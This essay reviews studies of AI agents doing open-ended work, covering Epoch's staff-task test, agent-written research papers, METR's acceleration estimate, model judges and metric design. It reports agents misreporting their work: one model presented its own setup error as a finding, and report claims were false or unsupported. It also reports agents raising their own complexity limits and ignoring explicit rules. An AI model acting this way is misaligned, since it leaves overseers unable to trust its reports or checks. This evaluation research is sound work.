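Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test from its staff's ordinary tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, one attempt per task, and no human help. The score was the share of rubric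 items met, and the rubric listed what Epoch would expect from a human employee's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65%. In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models analyzed a data center at a contractor's level, but no model could replace an employee in either round.

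Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so someone choosing between them by that index would have expected no difference. But the true difference may be smaller than 17 points, because with 11 tasks, as in October, a single task can move an average by up to 9 points.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's style. In November, the models reused existing ideas on research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any loop in which the agent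 decides whether its new version is an improvement.

Fewer tasks now need a person. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Two research papers in six days

Epoch's tasks came with a fairly clear product, such as a chart or a short report. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents much less guidance in a study summarized in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Frontier agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, to answer the questions and write a paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers because neither original paper was public. The original researchers, who had each spent months on the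 same question, reviewed the results.

The reviewers rejected both papers without hesitation. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

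The agents also had AI tools for reviewing their drafts. These tools found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. So at least part of the problem was how the agents handled criticism. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this was because the agents lacked creativity or because they could not let go of an early idea.

Some of the failures came from ignoring explicit rules rather than from poor judgment. The agents broke rules about how long to explore, how often to get a review and how long the paper could be. A harness can enforce all three, so a better setup might have produced somewhat better papers. One reader of the essay similarly pointed out that the study tested a model together with a particular harness.

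Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for their position on whether AI will soon automate AI research, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. The rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail at research, though the logs are better evidence of how they fail. Several of the same habits also appeared in Epoch's test.

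### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

In the same month as Epoch's second round, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch's results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

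METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points to a similar pattern. The three metrics that showed acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can therefore train models on the result. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

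METR has since added such tasks to its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. But models improved at the task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

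A large speed-up in checkable work may speed up the whole project only modestly. Suppose half the time on a project goes into coding and tuning, and agents make that half a hundred times faster. By the formula used earlier for kernels, the whole project becomes only about 1.98 times as fast, or 1/(0.5 + 0.005), because choosing what to build takes as long as before. Kirgis and colleagues expect bottlenecks of this kind to limit AI progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. For somebody assigning work today, the forecast matters less than separating the coding and tuning, which can go into a ratchet, from the rest, which needs another approach.

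### Measuring the part that can be measured

The easiest substitute is to measure whatever a program can check and leave the rest to a reviewer. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, limits on function length, argument count and complexity caught common AI mistakes before the author had to look for them. Rules about which folders could import from which also worked. The agent broke them a handful of times and corrected itself each time.

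These checks cover only what can be expressed with file names, imports and counts. The author was surprised by how much they covered, but worried about an "illusion of quality" and about an agent that responds to every warning with another over-engineered rewrite.

The author also let the agent raise a limit slightly when it judged that rewriting the code wasn't worthwhile. The agent often raised the complexity limit, but suggested good rewrites when pressed. For that one rule, the author had forgotten to include a message that raising the limit should be a rare exception. A limit the agent can raise by itself isn't a ratchet, however good the reasons it gives. The list of exceptions still showed the author where to start reading.

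A team can also estimate maintainability before later changes are needed. It could write down three changes it expects to need within a year, such as adding a currency, and have a fresh agent make each of them in both the old and the new version of the code. The number of files the agent has to edit and the number of tests it breaks give an estimate of how much work later changes will take. This estimate is still a proxy, and if the agent doing the redesign knows the three changes, it can prepare the code only for those, so the team should hide them from that agent.

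### Human graders and model judges

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller ones, so graders can show where the work fell short and see which points they disagree on. But averaging the items can be misleading. Hong and colleagues point out that a model scoring 65% isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. Every piece of work in the October round would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it. FrontierCode avoids this problem by giving zero to any change that fails an essential item.

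Graders should also work blind, without knowing which version is new or who made it. This removes one bias, but graders still differ in taste, which METR's merge study had to correct for. People are also too slow to grade a hundred proposals in a night.

A model can grade work that has no adequate metric, and it may agree with experts nearly as often as they agree with each other. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short anonymous note, reports that on complex work a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often when it assessed capable models from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5. Agreement was highest on the work of weak models, which is easy to tell from human work. A ratchet has to compare two versions that differ by a single change, so agreement could be lower there.

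Even a judge that is right two-thirds of the time makes a poor ratchet. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 10 improve the code and 90 make it slightly worse. The judge accepts about 7 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, so roughly four out of five accepted changes make the code worse. Taking the majority of three verdicts raises the judge's accuracy to 74% if its errors are independent, but it would still accept about 23 bad changes. If the judge is biased toward its own style, all three verdicts will share that bias and taking the majority won't help.

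Models seem more useful for criticizing work than for approving it. *Maintainability sensors* reports that Claude, given detailed instructions for reviewing the design, found three nearly identical files that would all need editing for any general change, and some login code in a place where nobody would look for it. A second run found a problem that the first had missed. A wrong approval does more harm than a wrong criticism, which a person can dismiss in a minute or two, because the approved work becomes the ratchet's new baseline.

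### When preferences go in a circle

Comparing a new version with the previous one is often easier than giving either a score. A reviewer who couldn't say whether a design deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may see at once which of two designs is better. But a person's comparisons, like a model's, can form a cycle in which B is preferred to A, C to B, and A to C, even when each comparison is sensible.

Suppose a reviewer likes both short and fast code. If two versions differ by more than 10 lines, the reviewer picks the shorter one. Otherwise, the reviewer picks the faster one.

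| Version | Length | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 lines | 30 ms |
| B | 108 lines | 20 ms |
| C | 116 lines | 10 ms |

The reviewer prefers B to A because B is faster and only 8 lines longer. For the same reason, the reviewer prefers C to B. But C is 16 lines longer than A, so the reviewer prefers A to C. A loop that follows these preferences would log three improvements and end up back at A.

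The ratchet's guarantee fails here because it depends on a numerical metric m, and no such metric can match these preferences. It would need m(B) > m(A), m(C) > m(B) and m(A) > m(C), which together imply that m(A) > m(A), a contradiction.

A panel's majority preferences can form a circle even when each member is consistent. Suppose three reviewers rank the versions, best first, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called Condorcet's paradox. If three people ranked three versions at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18, would produce a circle. Real reviewers agree more than that, so circles should be rarer in any given set of three, but a long loop goes through many versions and so has more chances to produce one.

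It may be hard to tell from the log that an agent is going in circles, because it seldom proposes exactly the same code twice. It might add a layer between two modules in round 5 and remove it in round 30, with a convincing explanation both times.

One way to stop the loop from circling is to accept a new version only if it beats every version accepted so far. Accepted versions then can't form a circle, because each has beaten all the earlier ones. If B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, a loop that starts from A accepts B and then rejects C because it loses to A. A loop that starts from B ends at C instead. The rule doesn't find a best version because these preferences don't define one. It also takes more comparisons as the run goes on, up to 21 per proposal after 20 accepted changes. Checking each proposal against only the starting version and two or three others takes fewer comparisons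 and would catch many circles.

A better solution, where people can agree, is to decide what matters most. If the team sets a response within 25 ms as a constraint and the shortest code as the target, A fails, B beats C, and the ranking is no longer circular.

### Working towards a specification

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) replaces the metric with a written list of everything a product claims to do. An agent repeatedly picks an item or a combination of items, tries to use the product as a customer would, records what breaks, fixes it and checks that nothing else broke. About 30% of the scenarios try a single feature, 50% combine several, and 20% attempt something the product can't do yet, to find out what is missing. The run is finished when every combination on the list has been tested.

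The tests compare the product's behaviour with something the agent that wrote the code can't fake. For a toolkit that trades on blockchains, they run transactions on a copy of the chain and check the balances. A separate agent with no knowledge of the code also tries each new feature. Roy has good reason for this, since 38 unit tests once passed while the feature they covered didn't work at all.

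Over seven weeks, the loop made more than 285 passes over two products and merged over 1,094 pull requests, at about 38 cents each. Roy reports no regressions on a fixed set of checks that test whether the system is at least as good as before. A regression outside those checks would go undetected. Roy also built the method and tested it without a comparison group, so the results show that such a loop can run for weeks, but not that it works better than another.

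Roy is only partly right that the loop avoids Goodhart's law because it "doesn't optimize for a metric; it converges toward a specification." The share of scenarios that work is also a metric, and the loop pushes it up. A list does have an advantage over a single score, because success on one item can't make up for failure on another. Its weakness, as Roy recognizes, is whatever it leaves out. For example, a product can do everything it claims while its code becomes steadily harder to change.

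Trying every combination also takes a long time. A scenario for the trading toolkit takes 80 to 230 minutes, so trying each of the 1,225 pairs of fifty features once would take 68 to 196 days of continuous running. Somebody again has to judge which combinations matter.

### Telling the agent what to value

A score shows which version performed better, but not whether the agent should rewrite an algorithm or adjust it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether a short statement of values can guide such choices. They took four groups of values from Schwartz's theory of human values, a standard scheme in psychology. The statement for openness to change, for instance, included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe small adjustment, while the one for conservation encouraged the opposite.

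Claude Opus 5 worked on six coding tasks, such as packing circles into a square and matching product records. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and each session started from the code saved in the previous one. Liang and colleagues did ten runs per task for each set of values and for each of two controls, one with no values and one with irrelevant text of similar length.

Cliff's delta measures the effect on held-out scores as the chance that a run with the values beats a run without them, minus the chance that it loses. Across all tasks, it was +0.38 for openness and −0.27 for conservation. If we ignore ties, runs with openness beat control runs about 69% of the time, and runs with conservation did so about 37% of the time. The irrelevant text made no clear difference.

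The effects depended on the task. Openness was clearly better than no values on two of the six. Self-transcendence, or concern for others and the wider world, improved results at packing circles (+0.56) but made them much worse at the number game 2048 (−0.88). When the agents could revise their own values, the differences shrank, and values drawn from the AI literature gave no detectable gain.

The agent could check its score as it worked on all six tasks, so the study is evidence that values can add something to a metric, but it doesn't test whether they can replace one. On work without a score, an instruction like "prefer deleting code to adding it" may well change what the agent builds, but someone still has to judge whether the result is better. It's worth trying two opposite statements on a small piece of the job first, since the result for 2048 would have been hard to predict.

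### Short assignments that end in a report

If the hard part is deciding what to do next, a person can make that decision. The agent gets a question and a few hours, then reports what it found, what it tried and dropped, and what it would do next. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a report at the end of the first day would have shown that the agents had abandoned their best ideas because of poor data, and a supervisor could have sent them back with five days left.

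This arrangement depends on a report that the agent writes, and Yang and colleagues found that such reports often contain false or unsupported claims. An honest report can also be wrong, as when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own setup error for a discovery. Asking for raw counts helps with both problems. Seeing that 22% of runs returned nothing would make most researchers suspect the setup, whatever the agent's explanation. Caveats also deserve suspicion, because the research agents used them instead of fixing the problem.

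The method takes more of a person's time than a ratchet does. Twelve reports over six days, at half an hour each, take six hours. That's little time for a research project, but for routine tuning it would waste the main advantage of an agent that can work alone.

### Is a rough metric better than none?

An agent without a metric will pick its own, which is the best argument for giving it a rough one. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task, the model focused on poorly chosen measures of success. A person who knows the purpose of the work can probably choose a better number, even if it is crude. A crude number can also help catch a bad version that nobody has time to read.

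The opposing argument is that effort goes to whatever someone counts, and everything else gets worse unnoticed. A 2025 study by He and colleagues, which Roy cites, examined projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the gain was gone by the third. Code-checker warnings rose by 30% and a measure of complexity by 42%, and those increases lasted. Anyone who judged the tool by the first month's output would have called it a success. These projects weren't running ratchets, though, and a second crude metric, complexity, revealed the damage, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on a single metric than against using metrics at all.

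Both arguments can be right about the same run at different times. Suppose five successive changes improve the measured part of the code by 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points, and each makes the unmeasured part 0.6 points worse. The first three changes produce a net gain of 5.2 points. The fourth and fifth each do more harm than good, but the ratchet keeps them because the metric still goes up. So a rough metric is most useful early on, when the gains are large, and it needs a stopping point well short of the maximum. After that, it works better as a constraint that prevents obvious decline while a person judges the rest.

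The team lead who wants code that is easier to work with might start with one module and a one-page comparison of two designs, before the agent edits anything. The lead picks one, and the agent does the work with the existing tests and import rules as constraints and no target. Afterwards, a fresh agent makes the three hidden changes in both the old and new versions, and a colleague who wasn't involved reads both and says which one they would rather maintain. This could take half a day of people's time, so it makes sense for a module the team changes every week but not for one it hardly touches.
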